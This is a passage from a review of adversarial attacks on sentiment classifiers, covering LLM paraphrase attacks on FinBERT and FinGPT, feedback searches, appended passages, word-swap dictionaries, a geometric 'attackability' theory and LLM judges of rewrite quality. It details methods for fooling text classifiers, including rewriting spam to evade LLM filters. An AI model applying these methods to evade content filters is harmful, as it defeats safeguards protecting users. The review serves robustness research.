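Here h_word is the share of words that changed, h_BERT is a similarity score computed from the embeddings of the words in the two texts, and τ₁ and τ₂ are limits that the experimenter sets. If a rewrite fails either test, the method returns the original text.

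The limit on changed words suits small edits better than rewriting. In a 20-word review, changing "great" to "awful" alters 5% of the words and reverses the opinion, while a faithful paraphrase might alter 60%, so a strict limit would rule out the paraphrase but allow the reversal. The similarity score may also miss the reversal, because words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings.

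Two additions made PromptAttack stronger. One puts five worked examples of the permitted edit into the prompt. The other tries edits at several levels and keeps any version that fools the target. On short film reviews, the success rate against GPT-3.5 reached 75%, compared with 33% for AdvGLUE, a ready-made collection of adversarial texts. The comparison somewhat favors PromptAttack, because other researchers wrote the AdvGLUE texts to fool BERT-type models, while PromptAttack could test its edits on GPT-3.5 itself. The targets are also several model generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

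### Generate many, then select

PromptAttack relies on the rewriter to guess what will fool the target. Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, replaced the guess with a measurement. They attacked FinBERT and FinGPT, an LLM adapted to finance, with a method that first appeared in a master's thesis, Can Türetken (2024), *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*. A journal published their joint paper in 2026. A review of it by Johnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the steps:

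1. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence, with instructions to keep its meaning and facts.
2. The attacker computes how similar each paraphrase is to the original according to GPT-4o, and again according to the target, and divides the first number by the second.
3. GPT-4o checks whether the three paraphrases with the highest ratios keep the sentiment of the original.
4. The attacker tests the ones that pass on the target.

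Johnsen reports that testing more than three gained almost nothing.

The ratio in the second step is

r(x′) = sim_strong(x, x′) / sim_target(x, x′)

where each similarity compares the embedding of the original x with that of the paraphrase x′. A high ratio means that the strong model places the two sentences close together and the target places them far apart. The target has then probably reacted to something other than the meaning, and its label is more likely to change.

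Johnsen gives the example "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million." The similarities below for three possible rewrites of this sentence are invented to show how the ratio works.

| Rewrite | Strong model | Target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Operating profit rose by 10 percent, from EUR 515 million to EUR 566 million." | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| B. "Operating profit was EUR 515 million before and is now EUR 566 million." | 0.94 | 0.60 | 1.57 |
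| C. "The company did well and earned more than EUR 500 million." | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 |

Rewrite A is faithful, but the target also scores it as nearly the same sentence as the original. B is the one the attacker wants. C has the highest ratio even though it omits both the earlier profit and the exact new one. From B to C, the strong model's similarity falls by 0.24, about a quarter of its 0.94, while the target's falls by 0.20, a third of its 0.60, so the ratio rises. A paraphrase can therefore get a higher ratio by drifting away from the original, as long as the target's similarity falls by a larger proportion than the strong model's.

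The method therefore needs a separate check, and checking sentiment alone isn't enough. C would pass a sentiment check because it is still good news about the company. An attacker who claims that the facts didn't change also has to compare the figures.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, state the problem in a way that rules out C from the start. In their version the attacker maximises the distance

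‖e_M(x′) − e_M(x)‖ subject to ‖e_P(x′) − e_P(x)‖ ≤ η

where e_M gives the target's embedding of a text, e_P gives the strong model's, and η is a limit on how far the meaning may move. If the strong model's embeddings all have length 1, the squared distance between two texts is 2 − 2 × their similarity. A minimum similarity of 0.90 then corresponds to η = √0.2, or about 0.45. Rewrite C lies at √0.6, about 0.77, and is out of bounds. Of the two that remain, B moves the target further and wins.

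Even B might fail, because a large change in the target's internal representation of a text doesn't always bring the text closer to the boundary between two labels. This is a reason to try several candidates, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measured the effect of their number. They generated up to 40 paraphrases for each of 185 company sentences that FinBERT had labelled correctly and discarded those too dissimilar from the original. The attack changed the label of about 11% of the sentences with four paraphrases per sentence, 31% with 25, and 39% with all of them. They conclude that a failed search is weak evidence that a classifier is robust, since a longer search might have succeeded.

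Leippold and Turetken call the method a white-box attack, while Johnsen calls it "a pure black-box attack" because it uses no gradients. The attacker also doesn't train anything or need to know the correct labels. But the second step requires the target's embeddings of the original and all 25 paraphrases, which a service that returns only "positive", "negative" or "neutral" doesn't provide, so "white-box" is the safer name.

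Anyone can download FinBERT and read its embeddings, but an outsider can't do this with a bank's private classifier. They would have to rank the paraphrases with a public model and hope that the private one reacts the same way. Johnsen's remark that anyone with access to GPT-4o could carry out the attack is therefore too strong.

The method doesn't use correct labels, so it can count a change from a wrong label to the right one as a success. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari avoided this by starting only from sentences that the target classifier had labelled correctly.

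### Search with feedback

In all these methods, the rewriter gets no information about how the target responded. A feedback search puts that response into the next prompt. Word-swap attacks used the same basic cycle before LLM rewriters existed. *Semantic Stealth* (Roa, Mahbub and colleagues, 2024) describes how they tried one change after another and kept those that helped. With an LLM, the attacker can change a whole sentence at a time and explain in plain words what went wrong with the last attempt.

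The word list VADER is a convenient target because anyone can work out its scores by hand. The attacker wants "The film lasts three hours, and the script is horrible" to be labelled positive while readers still see a negative review. The cut-offs for negative and positive labels are again −0.05 and +0.05.

| Round | New ending | VADER score | Label | Same opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "the script is horrible" | −0.54 | Negative | – |
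| 1 | "the script is good" | 0.44 | Positive | No |
| 2 | "the script is not good" | −0.34 | Negative | Yes, but milder |
| 3 | "the script is anything but good" | 0.59 | Positive | Yes, but milder |

The first attempt changes the label by reversing the opinion, so the meaning check rejects it. The second keeps the opinion and raises the score by 0.20. The attacker can tell the language model this and ask for the same criticism without the word "not". The third attempt succeeds because VADER scores "anything but good" as praise. An attacker who saw only labels would not have known that the second attempt had made progress.

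The meaning check has to compare every version with the original, not with the previous round's version. "Anything but good" is a fair paraphrase of "not good", but both are weaker than "horrible". A search that accepts a little softening in each round can end with a text that no longer has the reviewer's meaning, even though each change looked acceptable.

Some attacks first search for text that misleads the classifier and then rewrite it as fluent language. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one against financial models such as FinBERT. The rewritten text may no longer mislead the model, so the attacker has to test it again.

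### Adding a passage

An attacker can also add text to a review without changing the original wording. Roa and colleagues had an LLM write a passage to append to a film review. Their target was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which they had trained on IMDb reviews.

The LLM generates the passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the attacker takes the tokens that the LLM rates most likely to come next, adds each in turn to the review and the passage so far, and submits the result to the classifier. The attacker keeps the token that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. With 20 candidates per step and a 50-token passage, the attack takes 1,000 queries per review. It needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its internals, which Roa and colleagues call grey-box access.

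In the first version, the LLM did not see the review, and it tended to produce gibberish or strings of words with the opposite sentiment, such as "perfect perfect perfect". A later version gave the LLM the review and told it to paraphrase the text without changing the meaning. For a positive review of an Errol Flynn film, the LLM wrote a passage that praised his "unsurpassable acting" and a "breathtaking climactic ending". The classifier's label changed to negative, although a reader would take the passage as further praise.

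When the attacker considered the 20 most likely tokens at each step, the attack changed the label of 80% of positive reviews and 85% of negative ones, but many passages contained broken or invented words. Allowing only tokens above a minimum probability made the text more fluent and reduced the success rates to 16% for positive reviews and 45% for negative ones.

Roa and colleagues also used VADER to check whether the passages kept the sentiment of the review. In this more fluent version, VADER rated 44% of the successful passages for positive reviews as positive or neutral, but only 14% of those for negative reviews as negative or neutral. Of 500 negative reviews, about 227 changed label, only about 31 of them with a passage that VADER didn't rate positive. VADER is crude, as its reading of "anything but good" shows, but the gap is too large to ignore. A harsh review followed by a paragraph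 of praise is a mixed review, and a classifier that changes its label may be right.

Their last version keeps several partial passages at once and ranks them with a score that combines two aims:

score = α × L + (1 − α) × P

L is the classifier's loss, which is larger the less probability it gives to the correct label, and P describes how likely the passage is as a piece of text. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. (The published formula defines P as an average negative log-probability, which is larger for unlikely text. To favour fluent passages, as they intend, the search would have to subtract that term.)

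Raising α, the weight on the classifier's loss, changed how a negative review comparing a remake to an Elvis impersonator was rewritten. At 0.5 the rewrite was a good paraphrase beginning "Poor quality! Rent or purchase the authentic version instead", and the label stayed negative. At 0.7 it began "It's not great!", a milder judgement, and the label changed. At 1.0, where only the classifier's loss counted, the label also changed, but the passage broke down into repetitions of "compellingly strong".

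### Compared with swapping words

Older word-swap attacks are still useful now that LLMs can rewrite whole texts. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) build a dictionary of swaps in advance. For each of the 200 most frequent content words in a collection of film reviews, they repeatedly attacked 100 reviews containing the word and recorded the swaps that changed labels. They scored a swap higher if it worked often, lowered the classifier's confidence a lot and moved the text's embedding only a little. Changing "brilliant" to "brainy", for instance, is effective at turning a positive label negative. The reverse swap doesn't reliably turn a negative label positive, so they kept a separate dictionary for each direction.

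The attack applies the best swaps from the dictionary to a new review until the label changes, then undoes any that were unnecessary. Against a BERT model trained on film reviews, it took 27.49 queries on average, changed about 5% of the words and succeeded on 99.7% of the reviews. TextFooler needed about 107 queries in the same test. Jin and colleagues had reported 1,134 for it on long reviews, so query counts depend heavily on the target and the settings.

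The figure of 27 queries excludes the preparation and 2,000 practice attacks on the target, which at that rate would take about 55,000 queries. Without the practice, the attack still needed only 29 queries. With a dictionary built on a similar model instead of the target, it succeeded 98% of the time with 31 queries.

The word swaps lack fluency. Five English teachers read 100 of the altered texts and on average judged that 95.6 of them kept their original sentiment, so the opinions had mostly survived. But they rated the similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5 and called the texts "clunky" and "unnatural". A language model can rephrase the whole sentence, so it doesn't have to leave an awkward substitute such as "brainy" for "brilliant".

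| Method | What it needs from the target | What it may alter |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction | Nothing until the final test | Tone and wording, but no facts |
| Guided counterfactual edit | Nothing | Whatever carries the opinion |
| PromptAttack | A label for each attempt | A few letters or words, or the phrasing of the sentence |
| Generate and select | Embeddings of 26 texts, then a few labels | Wording and syntax |
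| Search with feedback | A label, or better a score, in every round | Whatever the prompt permits |
| Added passage | Scores for up to 1,000 texts | Nothing in the review, but adds up to 50 tokens |
| Word swaps from a dictionary | Large one-off preparation, then about 27 queries | About 5% of the words |

An attacker can't use the embedding ratio or the added passage directly on a private classifier that returns only labels. They can submit a few tone rewrites, run a feedback search without scores, or prepare the attack on a public model and try the results on the private one. Enhos and colleagues found that this last approach worked well when the two models were similar. They also found that the most effective swaps for BERT differ from those for older kinds of neural network. The public model therefore has to resemble the private one, but an outsider may not know what the private one is.

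## Why rewording changes the label

There are two main explanations for why a faithful rewrite can change a classifier's label. One is that classifiers depend on cue words, such as "rose" or "loss", that usually go with good or bad news, so adding or removing one can change the label. The other is that two wordings can be close together in one model's embeddings and far apart in another's, and an attacker can search for such pairs. Most of the evidence for both comes from FinBERT and company news.

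### Cue words

The weakness is plainest in word lists, which rely only on cue words. Leippold (2023), in *Sentiment spin*, used GPT-3 to attack the dictionaries that finance researchers still use to score company texts. The 2023 working-paper version reports a success rate close to 99% on the negative sentences of the Financial PhraseBank. Such attacks are easy because the same news can be reported without the cue word. For example, a list that contains "loss" will catch "The company made a loss of €5 million" but miss "The company spent €5 million more than it earned".

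Context-aware methods such as BERT were much more robust in Leippold's tests, presumably because they don't score each word separately. Leippold and Turetken then designed an attack for such models that uses the target's own embeddings to choose paraphrases. According to Johnsen, the attack lowered FinBERT's accuracy on the PhraseBank from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%, changing 30% of FinBERT's labels and 22% of FinGPT's. On two collections that neither model had trained on, it changed 54% of FinBERT's labels for finance tweets and 50% for financial news, and a little over 40% of FinGPT's for both.

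The PhraseBank figures for FinBERT are plausible. Bisharat and Hean measured the same 97.2% accuracy on the sentences with unanimous labels. The 26.2-point fall in accuracy also fits a 30% flip rate, because some of the changed labels were wrong before the attack.

Johnsen is partly right to conclude that the benchmark measures consistency with one particular phrasing. But FinBERT's 71.0% accuracy is close to a worst case, not its accuracy on ordinary rewordings, because the attacker picks the three most promising of 25 paraphrases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari found that a small random sample of paraphrases changes far fewer labels. A more aggressive search can change many more. Liu and colleagues report a 93.4% success rate against financial models such as FinBERT, although their attack may also allow larger changes to the text.

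Johnsen describes three kinds of sentence on which Leippold and Turetken's attack tends to succeed. One kind compares figures without a word for the direction of change. For example, "Operating profit rose to €566 million from €515 million" can be reworded as "From €515 million, operating profit reached €566 million", which reports the same increase but leaves the reader to compare the numbers. Both models often get such sentences wrong.

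Double negatives also cause errors. In the earlier example, FinBERT correctly labels the text positive when a loss "narrowed" but wrongly labels it negative when the loss "fell".

In the third kind, one trigger word outweighs the words around it. "Sales are expected to be between €950 million and €1 billion" is a neutral forecast. If the rewriter changes "be" to "fall", FinBERT labels it negative, although "fall between" only describes where the figure will lie. A person skimming the sentence might also misread it, so this kind is the least clear-cut of the three.

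Johnsen doesn't count how many flips each kind accounts for, so the examples show that cue words matter for some sentences but not how often. A missing direction word can't explain one of the examples, which changes "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" to "Operating profit increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million". A classifier can label the second sentence neutral even though it has two direction words, "increased" and "up". The missing "10 percent" might explain the change.

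### Flips to neutral and flips to the opposite

For anyone trading on a classifier's label, labeling good news as bad is a worse error than labeling it neutral, because it reverses the signal instead of losing it. Accuracy counts the two errors equally.

FinBERT and FinGPT differ here. FinGPT's labels mostly moved from positive to neutral: the attack did this to 35% of its positive labels on the finance tweets and 36% on the financial news, and direct changes from positive to negative stayed below 11%. FinBERT's labels moved between positive and neutral in both directions, and Johnsen puts its changes from positive to negative at over 20% on the PhraseBank. (It isn't clear whether that is a share of the positive sentences or of the flips.)

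The mean absolute error differs between a flip to neutral and a flip to the opposite label. If positive, neutral and negative count as 1, 0 and −1, the first adds an error of 1 and the second adds 2. Can Türetken reports errors of up to 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. Assuming that coding, FinBERT's larger error could come from more flips, more severe flips, or both.

Johnsen suggests that FinGPT defaults to neutral because its training covered a broader range of tasks. That may be so, but the two models also differ in size and architecture, and comparing just these two can't show which difference is responsible.

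### Swapping profit for loss

If FinBERT depends on cue words, it should also fail in the other direction, by keeping its label when the meaning reverses but the cue words stay. Cioboata and Bildea (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, starting with 657 sentences from the PhraseBank and the same two other collections. They used Google's LLM Gemini 2.5 Flash to select 317 that named a company or similar entity and gave a figure for its performance. They then prompted it to replace the key term in each sentence with its opposite from a fixed list ("profit" with "loss", "revenue" with "cost", "earnings" with "losses") and to leave all names and numbers alone.

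FinBERT kept its label on 288 of the 317 sentences, or 91%. Cioboata and Bildea call this the attack success rate, so they count an attack as successful when the label did not change. That is the "insensitive" outcome in the earlier table of four, whereas Leippold and Turetken were looking for "fooled". Cioboata and Bildea also write that the attack worked best on positive sentences, but by their own counts it worked slightly better on negative ones. FinBERT kept its label on 94 of the 100 sentences it first labelled negative and 191 of the 213 (90%) it first labelled positive. With samples of this size, the difference may be due to chance.

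The swaps in Cioboata and Bildea's examples vary in quality. Changing "earnings dropped" to "losses dropped" turns bad news into good news, and FinBERT's label stayed negative. The effect of changing "operating profit rose" to "operating cost rose" is less clear. They treat the new sentence as bad news, but costs normally rise when a company sells more, and many readers would call it neutral. They don't give results for each word pair, so the share of the 288 that come from cost swaps is unknown.

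They report no check by people that the swaps reversed the polarity. The scoring rule has problems of its own:

- They did not limit the test to sentences that FinBERT first labelled correctly. If FinBERT wrongly called good news bad and the swap then made it bad, the unchanged label is correct, but the test counts it as a failure.
- A change from positive to neutral counts as a correct response, even if the new sentence is clearly negative.

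These problems push the result in opposite directions, and even a large number of bad swaps wouldn't overturn it. If half of the swaps (158) had failed to reverse the polarity, and FinBERT had kept its label on all of them, it would still have kept its label on 130 of the 159 real reversals, or 82%. The exact rate is uncertain, but FinBERT very probably misses most reversals of this type.

Cioboata and Bildea propose that the label changes because FinBERT's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs the other words in a text, concentrates on numbers and on verbs such as "rose". They did not measure attention weights, and they list doing so as future work. They did check whether the swaps worked by changing the number of tokens, which would shift the position of every later word. The number stayed the same in 96% of pairs, and the success rate was about 91% for those pairs and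 92% for the rest. The rest were only about 12 sentences, so this is a weak check.

A simple model shows how far cue words alone could go. Give "rose" and "grew" a score of +1, "fell" and "dropped" −2, "loss" −2, "narrowed" +3 and every other word 0, then add up the scores. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the label that FinBERT reportedly gave in each of these cases:

| Core of the sentence | Total | FinBERT's label | Likely human reading |
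|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings dropped | −2 | Negative | Negative |
| Losses dropped | −4 | Negative | Positive |
| Operating profit rose | +1 | Positive | Positive |
| Operating cost rose | +1 | Positive | Negative or neutral |
| Operating profit grew | +1 | Positive | Positive |
| Operating loss grew | −1 | Negative | Negative |
| Net loss narrowed | +1 | Positive | Positive |
| Net loss fell | −4 | Negative | Positive |
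| Sales expected to be between two figures | 0 | Neutral | Neutral |
| Sales expected to fall between two figures | −2 | Negative | Neutral |

The pair "operating profit grew" and "operating loss grew" is one of the few swaps FinBERT got right, and Cioboata and Bildea suggest that the growing figures helped it understand the sentence. The toy list also gets the pair right, but this takes no understanding because the list simply gives "loss" more weight than "grew".

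Four freely chosen scores can easily match ten examples, so the match doesn't show that FinBERT adds up scores in this way. Real word lists also do far worse than FinBERT on the PhraseBank. A better test would use sentences in which the word list and a competent reader disagree. "The profit margin narrowed" is bad news, but the toy list scores it +3. If FinBERT calls it negative, it must be combining "narrowed" with what narrowed, at least in that case.

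### Two measures of closeness

The cue-word account identifies some of the words that matter, but it doesn't predict which sentences will flip, since many sentences containing "rose" or "fell" keep their label under attack. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use the geometry of the embeddings to try to predict which sentences will flip.

Their attacker, as before, moves the target's embedding as far as possible while the second model, here called the reference, places the new text within η of the original. Calculus would help to find the best direction, but there is no sentence halfway between "profit rose" and "profit increased". They therefore treat small rewordings of a text x as steps u in a continuous space with q dimensions, and describe each model near x by a matrix of rates of change, called a Jacobian. J_M belongs to the target and J_P to the reference. These give two further matrices:

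A = J_Mᵀ J_M and B = J_Pᵀ J_P

For a small step u, uᵀAu is approximately the squared distance that the target's embedding moves, and uᵀBu is the squared distance for the reference. The attacker wants the first to be large and the second small, so the best direction has the largest ratio:

λ*(x) = max over u ≠ 0 of (uᵀAu) / (uᵀBu)

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call λ* the attackability index. It is the top generalised eigenvalue of A and B, the largest λ for which Au = λBu has a nonzero solution u. An attacker with budget η can move the target's embedding by at most η√λ*.

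To change the label, the movement also has to go toward the boundary. A classifier such as FinBERT ends in a simple layer, the readout. With two labels, the readout computes a score wᵀe + b from the embedding e, where w is a direction of length 1 and b is a constant, and the label changes when the score crosses zero. The margin γ is the score's distance from zero. (For three labels, the relevant score is the gap between the correct label and its closest rival.) The farthest that the attacker can move the score is η√Σ_w, where

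Σ_w = wᵀ J_M B⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w

In this approximate model, a flip is possible exactly when η√Σ_w > γ, that is, when the budget η exceeds Z = γ/√Σ_w.

A case with two dimensions shows how the parts fit together. Let the target's Jacobian be diag(3, 1), which means that a step of length 1 along the first axis moves the target's embedding by 3 and the same step along the second axis moves it by 1. Let B be the identity matrix, so the reference moves by 1 either way. Then A = diag(9, 1), and the attackability index is 9. With a budget of 0.2, the target's embedding can move by at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the margin is 0.5. Whether the label can flip depends on the readout:

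| Direction of the readout | Σ_w | Farthest the score can move | Smallest budget for a flip | Flip at 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | 9 | 0.60 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Halfway between the axes | 5 | 0.45 | 0.22 | No |
| Second axis | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |

The attackability index is 9 in every row because it depends only on the embeddings. It gives the worst case over all possible readouts, so a particular classifier can be much safer. Here a flip is possible only if the readout lies within about 36 degrees of the first axis.

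Now suppose that the reference also moves by 3 for each step along the first axis, so B = diag(9, 1). The target is as sensitive as before, but the attackability index falls to 1. The score can now move by only 0.2 along the first axis, and the label can't flip. A change that moves both models equally uses up the attacker's budget as fast as it moves the target, so the attack depends on the two models responding differently to the same change. Leippold and Turetken's ratio of two similarities measures the same kind of difference one paraphrase at a time.

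Cue words are directions in which the target moves much more than the reference. Changing a loss that "narrowed" to one that "fell" presumably moves a good reference model a little and FinBERT a lot. The profit-to-loss swap should move a good reference a lot, but it moves FinBERT only a little. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari concentrate on the largest ratio, but the smallest generalised eigenvalue of the same two matrices would describe this insensitivity.

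This account depends on how well the reference tracks meaning. If the reference barely reacts to a real change in meaning, the ratio becomes huge, and a target that correctly changes its label looks vulnerable. This is a real risk for sentiment, since opposites often have similar embeddings. If the reference doesn't react at all in some direction, B has no inverse and the index is infinite, so the theory rules this case out by assumption. The experiments avoid it by adding a small constant to B.

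### Testing the geometry on FinBERT

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory with FinBERT as the target and a small general-purpose Sentence-BERT embedding model as the reference. They sampled 200 unanimously labelled sentences from the PhraseBank and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly. They estimated the matrices in two ways. One method replaced each word with a weighted blend of words from the whole vocabulary, which allows small continuous changes. The other used the paraphrases that Leippold and Turetken's attack generated in the search described earlier, with a median of 35 paraphrases per sentence for 185 sentences.

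The attackability index was always larger than Σ_w, as the theory requires, typically by a factor of about 110 with blended words and 30 with paraphrases. These are ratios of squared distances, so with blended words, rewording can move FinBERT's embedding in the worst direction roughly 11 times as far as it can move the score, and with paraphrases roughly 5 times as far. FinBERT's readout is therefore far from the worst case, and the index alone greatly overstates how easily its label flips.

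Z, which takes the readout and the margin into account, was much more useful. It predicted which sentences had a paraphrase that changed the label within a typical budget with an AUC of 0.91. This means that Z ranks a random sentence with such a flip as more vulnerable than a random sentence without one 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Z also had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the smallest distance at which a paraphrase changed the label. The paper reports that correlation for 184 sentences "over inputs that flip", but the search found flips for only about 39% of the 185, so the calculation may have included sentences without a flip.

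At the largest budget, the theory predicted that about 97% of sentences would flip, but the search found flips for only 39%. Some of the gap arose because the search's paraphrases rarely moved FinBERT's embedding in the direction that affects its label. The rest comes from the approximation, since every flip needed a larger change than Z predicted. Z is therefore useful for ranking sentences by vulnerability, but not for estimating how much rewording each can withstand.

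A linear model of a nonlinear network should produce this overestimate at these distances. With blended words, the linear prediction followed FinBERT's actual movement up to a budget of about 0.03, after which the actual movement levelled off. The closest real paraphrases lay at about 0.25, some eight times as far, so even small rewordings fall outside the range in which the linear prediction is accurate. In tests on 185 short sentences, Z still ranked the sentences well for FinBERT, but the theory doesn't guarantee that this will hold for another classifier or for long texts.

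Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari do not report any human check that the paraphrases kept their polarity. They rely on the attack's own LLM screening and on the similarity limit.

### General LLMs as classifiers

Johnsen contrasts FinBERT with the strongest LLMs: "Frontier models read; FinBERT-class models pattern-match." The attack on FinBERT can't support the claim about frontier models. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and checked their sentiment, so the experiment judged the other models against it, and nobody attacked GPT-4o itself.

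Ochieng and colleagues did test LLMs as classifiers, on the Nairobi health messages that GPT-4 had rewritten to reverse their sentiment. They report "effective F1", the F1 score multiplied by the share of messages for which the model returned a valid label. On that measure most of the smaller models collapsed:

| Model | Effective F1, original messages | Effective F1, flipped messages | Share of flipped messages labelled | F1 on those it labelled |
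|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.96 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4-32k | 0.97 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Phi-4 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 99.5% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.94 | 0.47 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.89 | 0.47 | 47.6% | 0.98 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 47.4% | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.78 | 0.35 | 37.6% | 0.93 |

The last column is the effective F1 on flipped messages divided by the share labelled. Gemma and Mistral did as well as GPT-4 on the messages they labelled. Their scores fell because they returned no valid label for more than half of the messages, which is a serious fault in a classifier but different from misclassifying the sentiment. The unlabelled messages may have been harder, which would inflate the last column. However, three models from different developers labelled almost exactly the same share, which suggests that something in the set-up caused the missing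 labels. Only Phi-4 both labelled nearly everything and was often wrong, mainly on messages that GPT-4 had made positive.

GPT-4's own score may partly measure how consistently it interprets its own writing, because it wrote and selected the flipped messages as well as classifying them. Six people rated a sample of 50 and found the reversal clear in 79% of cases. GPT-4 agreed with the intended label 98% of the time, so it agreed on many messages that people found unclear.

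This test was also easier than the profit-to-loss swap. Most of GPT-4's edits changed the words, phrases, tone or emoji that carried the sentiment, so even a classifier that relies only on cue words could get many of them right. In "operating cost rose", by contrast, the cue word "rose" is still there. High scores on the Nairobi messages therefore don't show that LLMs avoid FinBERT's weakness.

Valverde-Rebaza, Rendón and colleagues (2026) repeated the design in Spanish in *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse*, using 1,354 social media posts about the 2024 Mexican elections, each labelled by three native speakers. They reversed the sentiment of the 917 non-neutral posts. GPT-4.1-mini was the steadiest of the three models they tested, while the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 did markedly worse on the reversed posts.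 Adding worked examples to the prompt helped only a little.

In this study each model rewrote the posts, selected the best of its three rewrites and then classified the result. A model could therefore score low because it misjudged a good reversal or because it wrote a poor one, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the scores. A model that writes crude, obvious reversals would also have an easier classification task. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe the whole process of writing, selecting and classifying. They would have to test all three models on the same reversed posts, after people had confirmed the new polarity, to compare them as classifiers.

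Both studies test whether an LLM changes its label when the opinion reverses. Neither tests whether it keeps its label when a rewrite preserves the opinion, which FinBERT failed to do under Leippold and Turetken's attack. PromptAttack did test this, but on the much older GPT-3.5.

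## How LLM judges decide whether a flip counts

Researchers with hundreds of rewrites to check usually ask an LLM whether each one changed the polarity and kept the meaning, then compute the success rate from its answers. That rate will be too high if the judge accepts bad rewrites and too low if it rejects good ones.

### What a judge can check

A judge can check meaning, polarity and naturalness, and a rewrite can pass on two of these and fail on the third. Take the sentence "The script is horrible":

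- "The acting is horrible" is natural and still negative, but it makes a different claim.
- "The script is wonderful" is natural and has the opposite polarity.
- "Horrible the script it is" keeps the meaning and the polarity but sounds odd.

The answers that count as success depend on the kind of rewrite.

| Question | Label-preserving rewrite | Tone rewrite | Counterfactual edit |
|---|---|---|---|
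| Are the stated facts the same? | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from the opinion |
| Is the polarity the same for a reader? | Yes | Either, but the researcher has to report which | No |
| Does the text read naturally? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A judge that answers only one question leaves gaps, as the sentiment check in Leippold and Turetken's attack did for company figures.

Naturalness is the easiest condition for an LLM rewriter to meet, and meeting it is no evidence that the other two are met. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) keep the first half of a text and have a small language model write a new second half, which can easily change what the text says. They then asked ChatGPT to compare their rewrites with those of a rival attack, and it preferred theirs in 108 of 166 comparisons on naturalness, 112 on grammar and 95 on preserving meaning. The 95 wins don't show that the meaning survived,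 because the better of two rewrites can still change it.

Four people also rated the texts from 1 to 5. They gave the rewrites about 3.8 for meaning. They rated the rewrites slightly more natural than the originals (4.11 against 3.93 in one collection and 3.87 against 3.64 in another) because the originals were informal online texts with faulty grammar. A rewrite's naturalness score is therefore hard to interpret without the original's score.

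### What the wording lets through

Tahmasebi and colleagues asked their judge whether two news articles present "the same factual information regardless of sentiment", and allowed only yes or no. This question suits tone rewrites, since a judge that follows it should accept "Sales slumped 12%" in place of "Sales fell 12%". But like the style-transfer prompts that ignore sentiment, it can't be used to show that a rewrite preserved the label.

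Ochieng and colleagues asked the LLM judge to score 0 or 1 for whether the "core meaning" survived "aside from the sentiment". In one message they list as a successful flip, the writer had a cough so bad that their chest hurt. GPT-4's version says that the cough and the chest pain are gone. It keeps the topic but reverses the reported fact, so the right score depends on whether "core meaning" refers to the topic or to what the message reports. For "Hahaha", which became "This is not funny at all", it's hard to say what meaning is left once the sentiment is set aside.

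Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, asked for a similarity score from 1 to 10. They attacked LLMs that filter spam and other unwanted text, and counted a rewrite as a success if it still served the attacker's purpose. In one example, a text message tells the reader to phone about a customer service announcement. The rewrite invents a billing change and a subscription that began on 1 February. They still judged it effective because it gets the reader to phone the same number. Someone testing a classifier of company news would have to reject a rewrite with invented facts, even if it served its purpose.

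### Scales and thresholds

When an LLM judge answers a yes-or-no question, the model decides how much change is too much. When it gives a score on a numerical scale, the researcher has to pick the threshold, and the same score can mean different things from different models.

Sultana and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B gave scores of 1 or 2 to pairs it treated as different and 6 or more to pairs it treated as similar, and never used 3, 4 or 5. They set its threshold at 6. GPT-4o's scores were more stable, and they set its threshold at 7 because that threshold gave better rewrites.

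The choice of threshold mattered a great deal for Llama. On spam messages, the attack succeeded 62.9% of the time with a threshold of 5 and 63.5% with 6, as the gap in Llama's scores would predict. With 7, the rate fell by more than a third, to 40.6%, though the classifier was the same.

For GPT-4o, the success rate on spam messages was 48.5% with a threshold of 5 and 51.5% with a threshold of 7. A stricter threshold can't make success easier, so the increase must come from variation between runs. The paper also reports both 75% and 69% for what appears to be the same experiment on toxic comments, so differences of a few points in such tables mean little.

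A similarity threshold can't filter out bad rewrites that the judge scores highly. When Sultana and colleagues read the spam rewrites from the simpler of their two attacks, they found that many were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them, yet the Llama judge had scored them as highly similar. The judge's leniency probably explains some of the simpler attack's apparent lead over the more elaborate one on spam against Llama. Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as the judge instead. They also found fake-news rewrites that contained invented scenarios but got high similarity scores.

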